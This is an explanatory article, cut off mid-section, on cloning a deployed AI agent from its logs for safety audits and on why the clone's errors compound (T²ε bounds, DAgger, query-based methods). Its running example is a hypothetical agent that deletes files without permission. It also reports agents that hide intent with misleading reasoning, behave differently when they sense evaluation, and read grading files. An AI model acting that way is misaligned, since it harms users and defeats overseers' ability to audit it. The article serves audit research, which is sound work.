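# Cloning a deployed AI agent from its logs for safety audits, and how the clone's errors compound

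## Cloning an agent from its logs, and why an auditor might do it

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, sees the result, and chooses again until the task is over. Organisations that deploy agents often log these steps. Behavioural cloning uses the logs to train a second model, the clone, to predict what the original agent did next from what it had seen up to that point. The method dates from the late 1980s, when the ALVINN project trained a neural network to steer a van by imitating a human driver. Since then, it has usually been used to pass on a skill.

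A safety auditor who cannot run the original agent freely could run a clone instead, put it in situations the original never met, and watch for misconduct. This only works if the clone behaves as the original would, including its bad habits, and keeps doing so once it acts on its own.

The example throughout is an imaginary agent that maintains software for a company, takes 50 actions per episode (one task from start to finish), and sometimes deletes files without permission. Fifty is an ordinary number for agents built on language models, which take tens to hundreds of steps per task according to *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), an attempt to recover the structure of agents' behaviour from their logs.

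### Policies, states and rollouts

The terms "policy", "action" and "state" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The state is everything the next action depends on. For the file-deleting agent, an action is one command, and the state is the interaction so far: the instructions, the earlier commands and their output. The contents of the disk become part of the state only when the agent looks at them.

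A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on), and the horizon T is the number of actions, here 50. Santana uses "rollout" as another word for trajectory, but in an audit it is more useful to reserve the word for an episode in which a policy chooses the actions and so affects the states it encounters next. A clone can predict the actions in a log without performing a rollout.

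### The cloning procedure

Suppose the company gives the auditor logs of 1,000 episodes. The auditor splits them into 50,000 state-action pairs, each recording what the agent had seen and what it did next. Training treats these pairs as independent, even though they aren't. This does less harm when each state includes the full history.

Then the auditor picks a model class, which is the family of models that training will search. A small neural network may be enough for an agent that parks a car. For a language-model agent, the natural choice is another language model whose weights the auditor holds. Coarser models can also fit the logs well. *Automata from Agent Traces* used a finite state machine, which is a diagram of a few situations with arrows for the moves between them. A single machine perfectly fitted the traces of four different chat models. Because the same machine fitted all four,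 it is useful for describing the system around the models but does little to help an auditor predict what one particular model would do.

Training adjusts the clone's parameters θ to minimise a prediction loss. Where the actions form a fixed list, the standard loss over M pairs is

L(θ) = −(1/M) Σ ln π_θ(a_j | s_j)

Each term is zero if the clone gave the logged action a probability of one, 0.69 if it gave one half, and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the loss uses the squared difference between the clone's action and the logged one instead of the logarithm. A language model's action is a string of tokens (word fragments), and the loss averages over them. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of training web-browsing agents on another agent's output, describes two variants, one that trains on the action tokens alone and one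 that also trains on the agent's written reasoning. Every token within a training example has the same weight, including filler, so the few tokens that turn a harmless command into a deletion contribute very little to the loss.

The last step is to test the clone on logs not used in training. The auditor should hold back whole episodes, preferably the latest ones, because neighbouring steps of the same episode are near copies of each other. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) split its data this way, though its logs came from a business process rather than an AI agent. It fitted a simulated agent on the first 80% of cases by date and tested it on the final 20%. At one setting, the fitted model predicted that the agent would get 67.5% of its unassisted steps right, and the agent got 63.7% right on the held-out cases.

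Such a test measures the clone's per-step error ε, the average probability that the clone and the original choose differently in states the original visited. In a rollout, the clone must also act in states that its own mistakes led to, which the test doesn't cover, so in the worst case its total error grows with the square of the number of steps.

### What the logs hold and what they lack

Agent logs can be very large and still lack detail. The software company Elastic wrote a 280-line script that records every tool call its staff's coding agents make, and collected more than 13 million calls from over 1,100 machines. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) explains that an outside observer of a web agent typically has the text the agent emitted, the actions it executed and the environment's feedback, but not the model's parameters, its hidden states or the probabilities it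 gave to the alternatives. The testing framework in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) keeps a fuller record. It logs each resource access, message between components and change of state, and takes snapshots of the environment before and after the run.

A log may omit several things that shaped the original agent's choices. It may contain only the final commands, for example, and not the agent's reasoning. Logged reasoning can also be unreliable. In the attacks simulated in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a compromised agent may write misleading reasoning to hide its intent.

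The log may also lack the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the agent, or may hold a tidied version of what the agent read. Tidying matters because a model can act differently when the same information is presented differently. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, gave a GPT model the same numbers as plain text, as a table, and as text with irrelevant material added. On a scale where 0 means identical action probabilities and 1 means no overlap, the versions differed by 0.311 on average, against 0.069 between repeated measurements of the same version. A clone trained on a reformatted log therefore learns to match the original agent's actions to inputs that the agent never saw in that form.

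Logs can also omit tool state. If the file-deleting agent runs a clean-up script, a log of tool calls shows the script's name but perhaps not the files it removed. *AgentSpy* (2026) addresses this by running agents in isolation and recording the system calls and network traffic of every process they start. Among executions that passed all their tests, these records showed unrelated activity in 18% and reads of the grading files in 7%.

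Sampling settings determine how much randomness goes into each choice, and they too can be missing from the logs. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) extracted rules from actions that small control agents had sampled at random, then evaluated the rules under settings that always take the most probable action. With this mismatch, picking rules by confidence did worse than picking them at random. When Liu rebuilt the rules under matching settings, picking by confidence did better.

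Logs may also come from an older version of the model. Ezaki and colleagues caution that a model can change even if its name doesn't. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how quickly logs become outdated. They took test conditions from the training logs of three simulated agents and reran them with the finished agents. The outcome changed in 2.0% of cases for a parking agent, 7.9% for a humanoid that had to stay upright and 10.0% for a driving agent. Because the parking agent rarely failed, changes in 2.0% of cases were enough to cut its failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%. A clone trained on the old logs would imitate the earlier version of the agent.

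All these gaps distort the clone in the same way. Suppose the original deletes files only when its system prompt warns that storage is expensive, and the log omits the prompt. In the log, identical states are sometimes followed by deletion and sometimes not, so the clone can do no better than delete at random, at the overall rate in the log. An auditor would then report that the agent is erratic when it actually follows a rule. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) makes the general point that a safety claim is only as good as the cues the trace retained.

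### Reasons for wanting a clone

*Would this change your answer?* (2026), which trained models to predict how their own answers would change under altered conditions, concedes that such predictions are not useful in themselves, because one could just run the altered case. The same objection applies to clones, so an auditor would build one mostly because they cannot run the original agent, or would rather not.

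An outside auditor might clone an agent because only its logs are available. The company may share logs but refuse access to the agent, or the developer may have retired the model. A less pressing reason is to save money. A single simulation by Ezaki and colleagues, with 17 agents taking 100 steps each, needs 1,700 calls to a language model, and they trained surrogates (cheap stand-in models) to see whether these could replace the calls. Testing a live system can also be dangerous, since an agent being tested for whether it will delete the company's files may actually delete them. Staged tests avoid that danger, but *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* notes that they often use prompts that look unlike ordinary use, and that models sometimes infer they are being evaluated and behave differently. Deployment logs at least record how the agent behaved in real use.

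An auditor may also want to examine an agent's internal activity, but many commercial models reveal only their output. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) uses a small open-weight model instead, one whose parameters anybody can download. The small model reads the context, the tool descriptions and the action that the hidden model chose, and computes from its own probabilities how confident one should be in that action. It is a surrogate but not a clone, since it has not learned from the agent's logs. A clone would in principle allow more, because the auditor could examine its internal activity when it chooses, for example, to delete a file. However, the clone is trained only to match the agent's actions, so it may reach the same action by a different computation.

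An auditor who builds a clone to save money can still check its findings with a few expensive runs of the original agent, but nobody can do this if the original model has been retired.

### Four questions an audit can ask

An auditor may want to know what the agent did, how often it misbehaves in familiar traffic, what it would do in a new situation, or what its worst behaviour is. People tend to treat these as a single question about "safety", but a clone is much more useful for answering some of them than others.

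An auditor who wants to know what an agent did should read its logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that only logs show how and why an agent reached its result. Reading them is hard. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues describe violations that are rare, sometimes deliberately hidden, and sometimes visible only by comparing several traces. A clone cannot show what the original agent did, because the clone's actions are new events.

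An auditor can estimate how often an agent misbehaves in familiar traffic by counting cases in its logs. OpenAI has estimated rates down to 0.001% from 100,000 sampled responses, a sample size that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case if the true rate is about 0.003%. If the file-deleting agent misbehaves in one episode out of 50, then 1,000 logged episodes should contain about 20 deletions. Generating a million more episodes with the clone would give a more precise estimate of the clone's rate but add no evidence about the original's.

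A clone can seem useful when an auditor wants to know how the agent would act in a new situation, such as when the disk is full and its user cannot be reached. The logs may contain no such episode. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) uses the term "audit blind spots" for regions that the audited policy often visits but the logs barely cover. Collecting more logs from the policy that produced them cannot fill the gap if that policy never visits those regions. The paper's remedy is to run a small number of targeted live trials. This remedy also assumes that the auditor knows the audited policy's action probabilities, but an auditor who needs a clone does not know them.

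Finding an agent's worst behaviour requires a search. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A clone is best suited to the first, provided someone can confirm the failure on the original agent. It is much weaker evidence of safety, because its logs may be missing dangerous behaviour. *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitoring method, estimates the chances of moving from one state to another by counting moves in agents' traces, and when the traces are sparse, dangerous states can wrongly look unreachable. Similarly, if a clone never deletes anything in 10,000 attempts, the reason may only be that the logs were sparse.

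### Where clone and original come apart

Imperfect fitting is the most familiar reason a clone differs from its original. The clone may be too small, or the logs too few. Chance in training also contributes. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the copier had the original's complete training data and settings, and the copy still agreed with the original at most 93.4% of the time. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), which copied models for tabular data, medical images and text, warns that a copy that looks faithful overall may differ from its original on specific inputs, and names auditing among the uses at risk.

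A clone of a language-model agent can also go wrong because it starts as a different model. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that further training on harmless agent logs made models better at their tasks but also more likely to carry out harmful instructions. If a clone deletes files, the cloning itself may therefore have caused that behavior.

Drift is a separate problem, caused by the clone's own actions. For example, the clone might mistype a directory name at step 12 and get an error message that the original never saw. At step 13 it must act in a state its training did not prepare it for, so another mistake becomes more likely, and the episode moves further from what the original would have done. This difference between the states in training and in use is called covariate shift. Ezaki and colleagues encountered it with their surrogates. All three predicted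 held-out responses well enough to meet criteria fixed in advance, but only one had adequate training coverage of the states that arose once agents interacted. A revised version of that surrogate improved average predictions on new runs, though not for every outcome. The researchers stopped work on the other two before that stage.

When an auditor puts the clone in a new situation, such as a full disk or an absent user, the situation is unfamiliar from the first step, before the clone has made any mistake. Xu and colleagues measured the probability that their model ranks a failing test condition above a passing one, where 0.5 is chance. For the parking agent, it was about 0.82 on familiar kinds of condition and 0.63 when the target was a parking slot absent from the training data. Their model imitates the environment as well as the agent, so the drop can't be attributed to the cloned agent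 alone. Testing on held-out ordinary logs would not have revealed this problem or the drift.

### Fidelity and performance

Researchers in imitation learning mostly want the learner to do the task well. Santana writes that behavioural cloning assumes an expert who acts optimally, and lists flawed demonstrations among the causes of problems. If the demonstrator overshoots a turn, the learner will too. An auditor, though, wants the clone to reproduce such mistakes. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), a study of attacks that copy a model by querying it, distinguishes accuracy, which is agreement with the right answer, from fidelity, which is agreement with the original on any input. The two aims conflict when the original makes mistakes, because a faithful copy has to repeat them.

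So a clone that finishes more tasks than the file-deleting agent but deletes no files is a faulty surrogate, even if it would be more useful as an agent. Such a clone is easy to build by accident. Removing failed episodes before training is sensible when the goal is a useful agent, but it also removes many of the deletions.

Always taking the clone's most probable action does the same harm, but the harm is harder to notice. Suppose each 50-step episode contains one risky step where the original deletes files 2% of the time. A clone that always takes the most likely action never deletes files there, so an auditor would miss the behaviour the audit was about. If the clone matches the original everywhere else, its per-step error is only 0.02 divided by 50, or 0.04%.

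Equal scores are no better as a check because, as Liu notes, two policies can earn the same reward and act differently in the same states. In Liu's experiments, independently trained policies shared a good part of the rules extracted from their logs, but they chose the same action in only 51.4% of new states, about the rate expected by chance.

### The closest existing proposal

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to audit a deployed language-model agent through a clone trained on its logs. *DreamTest* comes closest, but it tests agents trained by reinforcement learning to park, balance or drive in simulation. Xu and colleagues use each agent's training log to train a model that predicts the next observation, the reward, whether the episode ends, whether it ends in failure, and the agent's next action. They train the action part by behavioural cloning. Given a new test condition,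 such as a road layout, the model generates several episodes by feeding its own predictions back in at every step, without running the simulator or the real agent. The researchers compute a failure score from these episodes. A search then picks 50 conditions in which the agent seems likely to fail, and the researchers run the real agent on those.

With ten such models averaged and the best search method for each agent, the 50 proposals yielded on average 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. The best competing surrogates, which predict the outcome directly from the test condition without generating an imagined episode, yielded 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. Choosing parking conditions at random yielded 0.5. The method helps find failures, but more than half of the proposals in every setting either passed or repeated a failure already in the log, and an auditor could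 not have identified those without running the proposals on the real agent.

Engineers have used this arrangement before. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes earlier work in which engineers search a fast surrogate of a slow control system for a violation, check it on the real system, and correct the surrogate if the alarm was false. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) applies a similar idea to controllers that contain neural networks, using simple programs as surrogates.

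A deployed language-model agent is harder to clone than any of these. Xu and colleagues had training logs, which include the mistakes of an agent still learning, whereas a deployment log mostly shows a finished agent doing its usual work. They also had a pass or fail label for each episode and, most importantly, still had the original agent. Anyone judging the idea for language-model agents has to rely on related evidence, starting with the mathematics of what happens when a clone acts on its own.

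## Theory: how small errors grow when a clone is run

Suppose a clone of the file-deleting agent picks a different action from the original at 1% of the steps in held-out logs. A held-out test gives the clone the logged history at every step, so it averages half a mistake per 50-step episode. When the clone runs alone, a mistake changes what it sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the upper bound on its expected number of mistakes then grows with the square of the episode's length.

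### From one wrong step to a wrong episode

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result in a form that is easy to follow. Each action has a cost between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the total cost that policy π runs up in an average episode of T steps. The cost can stand for anything the analyst cares about, such as a crash, a deleted file, or simply an action that the original would not have taken. With ε as the per-step error on the original's states, as before, the theorem is

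J(clone) ≤ J(original) + T²ε

To see why, imagine the clone and the original working on the same task side by side with the same luck, so that whenever they issue the same command, the computer returns the same output to both. Until they first disagree, they are in identical states, and these are states that the original visits. The chance that their first disagreement comes at step t is therefore no more than ε_t, the disagreement rate on the original's states at that step. Adding up the steps gives

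P(any disagreement) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T = Tε

This is the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. At about the same time, Syed and Schapire used it in the same way in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (2010). They separated the episodes in which the two policies agree throughout from the rest. Both policies produce the agreeing episodes equally often, so these cancel in the comparison.

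In an episode with a disagreement, the cost can rise by up to T, or 1 per step. At most a fraction Tε of episodes contain a disagreement, so the average added cost is at most T × Tε, or T²ε. With T = 50 and ε = 0.01, up to half the episodes contain a disagreement and the average added cost is at most 25. If the cost counts steps at which the clone does something the original would not, a clone that matched 99% of held-out actions could be wrong on an average of 25 of its 50 steps.

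When the original acts at random, even a perfect clone can choose differently. If the original tosses a coin between two equivalent commands, a clone that tosses its own coin will pick the other command half the time. The side-by-side argument still works if both use the same random draws, and ε is then the smallest disagreement rate that shared draws allow. In any one state, ε is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. At a step where the original deletes files 2% of the time and the clone never does, this distance is 0.02. An auditor can't read it off ordinary logs, because they show one sampled action per state and not the probabilities.

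Syed and Schapire also proved a guarantee that works from sampled actions, for a clone that always takes one fixed action in each state. If each step can earn a reward of at most 1, such a clone earns at most 2√ε T² less than the original. At T = 50 and ε = 0.01 that is 500, ten times the most an episode can earn, so the bound guarantees nothing. Their bound shrinks faster with ε when the original is close to optimal, because a clone can then disagree with the original and lose little reward. For example, an optimal original might choose at random between two equally good actions in every state. A clone that always picks the same one disagrees with it half the time and loses no reward. But the theory only limits lost reward, and an auditor may care about actions that the reward ignores. If one of the two actions is a deletion, the clone might never take it, and the auditor could miss the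 behaviour they are looking for.

### Kääriäinen's sequence

T²ε is only an upper limit, and real errors could in principle stay far below it. In 2006 the machine learning researcher Matti Kääriäinen gave an example, which Ross and colleagues report in a footnote, where errors do grow at this rate. The task is to predict a sequence of labels, each 0 or 1, using the current observation and the previous label. The predictor receives the correct previous label during training, but in use it receives its own previous prediction.

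One can build such a sequence by letting each observation determine whether the label repeats or switches. Suppose the predictor misreads one observation in a hundred. It then gets that label wrong, and every later label too, until a second misreading happens to flip it back. The label at step t is wrong whenever the number of misreadings so far is odd, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. Summing over T steps gives Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of wrong labels:

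T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

For T = 50 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 9.4 wrong labels, against 0.5 if someone corrects each previous label. By the fiftieth step the predictor is wrong 32% of the time, although it still misreads only 1% of observations. With the same ε, other lengths give these numbers of wrong labels:

| Steps | Previous label always corrected (Tε) | Predictor running alone | Upper limit (T²ε, but never above T) |
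|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 500 | 5 | 225.5 | 500 |

Going from 10 steps to 50 makes the sequence five times as long but multiplies the number of wrong labels by 18. John Langford discussed the example in a blog post, *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?*, and explained the two factors of T in a reply below it. There are T predictions to get wrong, and an error can persist to the end of the sequence. In another reply, a commenter who is apparently Kääriäinen added that the quadratic growth breaks down in long sequences because errors begin to cancel out. The number of wrong labels then approaches half the total, as it would with guessing.

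### Why the bound is tight

A bound is tight if some problem actually reaches it, so that nobody can prove a smaller one from the same information. Kääriäinen's sequence gets to about half of T²ε when T is small. Ross and colleagues cite an example from the 2010 paper that goes all the way, in which the clone's cost is

(1 − εT) J(original) + T²ε

The clone behaves like the original in most episodes, but it incurs the maximum loss at every step in the remaining fraction εT.

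The file-deleting agent could produce the same numbers. Suppose its first command in each episode opens one of two project directories, and the clone opens the wrong one half the time. In every other state that the original visits, the clone copies it perfectly. The clone's per-step error, averaged over the 50 steps of an episode, is 0.5 divided by 50, or 0.01. The original never opened the wrong directory, so the logs contain nothing about what to do there, and in the worst case every later action is wrong as well. Half of the episodes then have 50 wrong actions and the other half have none, so the average is 25, which equals the bound.

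An early mistake does the most harm because it can affect the most later steps. If the clone's errors are spread evenly over the episode, the limit falls by about half. In *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, their notes from a lecture by Bagnell, Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025) count only the steps after each mistake and get εT(T − 1)/2, or 12.25 in the example.

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives a construction for language models' written reasoning that also applies here. Each step has the same independent probability of error, and the first error puts the process in an error state permanently. With a 1% error rate, 39.5% of 50-step runs end in the error state, compared with a union bound of 50%. Runs spend an average of 10.9 steps there, compared with 9.4 in Kääriäinen's example, where a second error can undo the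 first.

So a per-step error of 1% can mean an average of 0.5, 9.4, 10.9 or 25 wrong steps. These averages differ only because of what happens after a mistake. Held-out logs contain no steps that follow one of the clone's mistakes, so a bigger test set of the same kind would not help. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a simulated car that drove off the road even though its errors on held-out data were close to its errors in training.

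Bagnell also suggests reading T as an effective horizon, meaning how long a single mistake can matter, rather than the number of decisions. If a mistyped directory name throws the clone off for five steps before it returns to familiar states, it still has 50 chances to make a mistake, but each one affects about 5 steps instead of up to 50. The added cost is then roughly 2.5. Researchers have since found other conditions under which errors grow more slowly, but an auditor who knows only ε and T can't rule out T²ε.

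### What the bound means for an audit

An auditor usually wants to know the probability that an episode contains a violation, not its total cost. The side-by-side argument covers this too, although the extension is a derivation from the proofs above and not a published theorem about audits. Take any event that depends only on the states and actions of an episode, such as a forbidden deletion at any point. If the clone and the original run with the same luck, the event can happen to one and not the other only if they disagreed somewhere. Therefore

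|P(event under the clone) − P(event under the original)| ≤ Tε

The absolute value matters because it limits the difference in both directions. Ross and colleagues state their theorem only as a limit on how much worse the clone can be than the original, the main concern of people who want a useful clone. An auditor who has watched a clone behave well needs a limit on how much worse the original can be. Replacing the cost C with 1 − C in their theorem gives that limit for total cost, and the side-by-side argument gives it for events.

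A very accurate clone, with a per-step error of 0.1%, would have a margin of 10 percentage points over 100-step episodes. That may be good enough for common misconduct. If the clone deletes files in 30% of episodes, the original does so in between 20% and 40%. With the 1% error used earlier and 50-step episodes, the same finding would only place the original between 0% and 80%.

A margin of 10 percentage points is useless for a violation that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, because the margin is a thousand times the violation rate. Even if the clone never commits the violation, the original could commit it in 10% of episodes. The clone could also commit it in 5% of episodes when the original never does.

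To shrink the margin to half the violation's rate, a better clone would need a per-step error of at most 0.00005%, or one disagreement in two million steps (20,000 episodes). Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 held-out episodes without a single disagreement. But if the violation really occurs once in 10,000 episodes, those 60,000 episodes should contain about six violations, which the auditor could count directly. The same is true at other rates, because counting violations and certifying the clone both take a number of episodes inversely proportional to the rate.

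An auditor can sometimes get a smaller margin from the same logs by counting episodes instead of steps. If the original and the clone are both deterministic, the share of held-out episodes with at least one disagreement is also a valid margin, and it is never larger than Tε. For example, if episodes last 100 steps, the per-step error is 0.001, and each affected episode contains ten disagreements, then 1% of episodes are affected and the margin is one percentage point instead of ten.

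All of this assumes that the clone runs in the same environment, and with the same mix of starting conditions, as the original did in the logs. Even then, the clone's errors may be concentrated in a few situations. If the disk is nearly full in 1% of logged episodes, a clone that disagrees with the original in 1% of episodes overall might disagree in every one of those. If no logged episode has a full disk, the bound doesn't limit the clone's errors when the disk is full. Moving the clone from the company's servers to a test machine can also break the assumption, because the directories and files it finds will differ from the first command onwards.

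### DAgger: asking the original again

The trouble starts in states the original never visited, so a natural remedy is to ask the original what it would do in them. Ross and Bagnell first proposed training a separate policy for each step. Their method trains a policy for step 1, runs it, asks the original what it would do at step 2 in the states that policy reaches, trains a second policy on the answers, and continues to the end. Each policy then learns from the kind of state it will face, but a 50-step episode needs 50 policies, trained one after another.

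Ross and colleagues replaced this with DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which trains a single policy in rounds:

1. Train a clone on the original's logs, as in ordinary behavioural cloning.
2. Run the clone for some episodes and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the original what it would do in each of those states. Record the answers without carrying them out.
4. Add the new pairs of states and answers to all the data collected so far.
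5. Train a new clone on the combined data and go back to step 2.
6. After the last round, compare the clones from all rounds on validation data and keep the best.

If the clone mistypes a directory name at step 12, the original now shows how it would respond to the error message, and the next clone can learn to recover the same way. Keeping the old data stops later clones from forgetting what earlier ones learned. Because the earliest clones may reach states that better ones never would, the method also lets the original choose some of the actions in the first rounds, with a probability that shrinks over time.

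The guarantee uses a different error rate. Let ε now be the rate at which the clone disagrees with the original in states that the clone itself visits. Then

J(clone) ≤ J(original) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the original takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with an episode in which the original takes every action, then gives the clone the first action, then the first two, and so on. At each change, the clone's new action differs from the original's with a probability that averages ε, and when it does, the cost rises by at most u. After T changes the clone controls the whole episode, and the cost has risen by at most uTε.

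Duisterhof and colleagues compare walking across a wide, flat field, where u is small because a wrong step is easy to correct, with walking along a narrow mountain ridge, where the same step may be fatal. In the file-deleting example, the original agent might need two extra steps to recover from a mistyped directory name. If no mistake were worse than that, u would be 2 and the bound would be 1 instead of 25. If the clone can erase the only copy of a file that every later step needs, u may be close to 50, which makes the bound about 25 again. Because u is a maximum over all available actions, a single irreversible command is enough to make it large, even if the clone hardly ever uses it.

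If the cost counts only disagreements with the original, u is at most 1, because no further disagreements occur once the original takes over. The bound on the number of disagreements is then Tε, or 0.5 in the running example. In this sense, DAgger removes the extra factor of T.

DAgger helps less when an auditor is interested in a single violation. Suppose an episode scores 1 if it contains a forbidden deletion and 0 otherwise. The wrong action might be the deletion itself, which raises the probability of a violation from nearly 0 to 1, so u is about 1. The margin is then Tε, the same as for ordinary cloning. (This is also derived from the theorem of Ross and colleagues.) With 100 steps and an error of 0.001, the margin is still 10 percentage points. DAgger may well produce a more faithful clone, because it trains on the states the clone reaches, but its guarantee doesn't make rare violations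 measurable.

The guarantee also requires many rounds of training. With unlimited data in each round, Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the resulting clones meets the bound to within a constant. With a limited number of episodes per round, their proof requires on the order of u²T² rounds. For T = 50, that is about 2,500 rounds even when u is 1, although their game experiments used only 20. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss function (one with a single well-defined minimum), which neural networks generally do not have.

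The ε in the guarantee is the error of the best policy in the model class on all the states collected, and nothing ensures that it is small. According to Bagnell, either the prediction problem becomes too hard for the learner as the data grow more varied, or one of the clones makes roughly Tε mistakes in imitating the original.

*How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) makes the comparison in terms of data instead of error rates. With N episodes and |S| possible states, the performance gap is of order |S|T²/N for cloning and u|S|T/N for DAgger. These formulas are of little use for a language-model agent, because its state is the entire interaction so far, which makes |S| astronomically large.

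### What DAgger costs an auditor

Step 3 requires the original. An auditor who has only logs, or whose original has been retired, can't use DAgger at all.

An auditor who can query the original agent may not need a clone. Labelling one 50-step episode of the clone takes 50 queries. Running the original for one episode on a test machine also takes 50, and it shows directly what the original does. If the auditor has only enough queries for 100 episodes and wants to know how often the original deletes files, the simplest plan is to run the original 100 times.

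Spending the queries on a clone makes more sense if access is about to end, for example because the developer will retire the model next month and auditors will have questions afterwards. It may also make sense if the audit must search far more episodes than the query budget allows, or if the auditor wants a model whose internal activity they can examine. Some companies might also agree to answer questions about individual states but refuse to let an outsider run the agent.

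In such cases, it helps to ask about fewer states. Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012) studied learners that ask the expert about individual states, using earlier answers to choose each one, so the expert doesn't have to demonstrate whole episodes. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, worked out when such questions help more than additional logs for the same labeling effort. In each round of their method, STAGGER, the current clone runs, the method picks one of the visited states at random, and the original agent labels only that state.

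Let C be the cost of one query relative to one logged step, R the most reward an episode can bring, and μ their version of u, the largest loss from a single wrong action. In their analysis, queries have the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ. If an episode can earn 50 and a mistake loses at most 2, queries are worth using as long as each costs much less than 25 logged steps. If one mistake can lose as much as a whole episode can, as with a single forbidden deletion, R/μ is 1. They assume a query costs at least as much as a logged step, so in that case the condition never holds.

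In simulated robot control, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks while using half as many labelled states. The theory assumes that the original agent is deterministic and that the model class contains an exact copy of it. An agent built on a language model may meet neither condition.

Li and Zhang's second method, WARM-STAGGER, is closer to the situation of an auditor with plenty of logs and a small query budget. It discards every candidate policy that contradicts the logs, then uses queries to choose among the rest. The queries therefore go towards questions that the logs leave open, such as how the original agent would respond to an error message it has never caused. The method's guarantee is not much worse than that of using either logs or queries alone, whichever is better.

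If an auditor has only a few hundred queries, it is probably better to use them to check the clone's findings than to retrain it. If the clone deletes files in some state, the auditor can put the original in the same state and see what it does. If the original deletes files there 2% of the time, the auditor needs about 149 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. A deletion would confirm that the original can delete files in that state, but the auditor would still not know how often the original gets there.

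## Theory: conditions that make the growth milder or worse

The T²ε bound uses only the clone's per-step error and the length of the episode. Researchers who assume more have derived results ranging from no growth in error with episode length to exponential growth. Much depends on realizability, the assumption that the clone's model class contains an exact copy of the original.

### Three regimes

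A car trained on human driving learns that braking usually follows braking, so once it brakes by mistake, it may keep braking. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to show how a clone's action can lead to its next mistake. The harm depends on whether the clone can represent the original and whether the original visits the states that the clone will reach. The paper distinguishes three regimes based on these two conditions.

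In the easy regime, the model class contains an exact copy of the agent. With enough logs, the per-step error ε shrinks towards zero, and T²ε shrinks with it. Spencer and colleagues found that the usual imitation learning benchmarks were in this regime and that plain cloning solved them. Good results on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that cloning will work on harder problems.

In the hard regime, the clone cannot match the original exactly, and it reaches states that the original never visits. More logs cannot remove all the error, and they don't show how to recover from those states. The T²ε bound then applies unless someone can query the original.

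The "Goldilocks" regime lies between these. The clone still can't copy the original exactly, but the original at least occasionally visits every state that the clone visits. Let C be the largest value, over all states s, of

P_clone(s) / P_original(s)

If the clone meets a certain error message in 5% of its steps and the original meets it in 1%, C is at least 5. The clone's error rate on its own states is then at most Cε, because no state counts more than C times as heavily as it did in the logs. Putting Cε into the DAgger guarantee, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost, gives TCuε. The older bound also still holds, so

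J(clone) ≤ J(original) + min(TCuε, T²ε)

Here ε is the error on the original's states, as in the theorem of Ross and colleagues. (Spencer and colleagues mistakenly refer to the clone's states when they restate that theorem.) With T = 50, ε = 0.01, u = 2 and C = 5, the limit on the added cost falls from 25 to 5. The improvement disappears once Cu reaches T, which happens here at C = 25. Spencer and colleagues also propose ALICE, a family of methods that can remove the factor C by correcting for the difference in states. These methods need a simulator but no further queries to the original.

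For an auditor asking whether an episode contained a violation, the Goldilocks regime gives no tighter a bound than ordinary cloning. As with DAgger, u is about 1 for this question, so the bound is TCε. Since C is at least 1, this is never smaller than ordinary cloning's margin of Tε.

C is also likely to be very large for a language-model agent. The agent's state is its whole history, and the ratio for a history is the product of the ratios for the actions in it. If at every step there is some command that the clone is 1.1 times as likely as the original to choose, then some history near the end of a 50-step episode is more than 100 times as likely under the clone as under the original. If the clone has any chance of writing a command that the original would never write, C is infinite.

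### Counting episodes instead of steps

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the bound need not depend on T when an exact copy exists. In the simplest case, the original is deterministic and the auditor has a finite list of deterministic candidates. Suppose the list contains a million candidates, including the original, and the auditor discards every candidate that contradicts any of 1,000 logged episodes.

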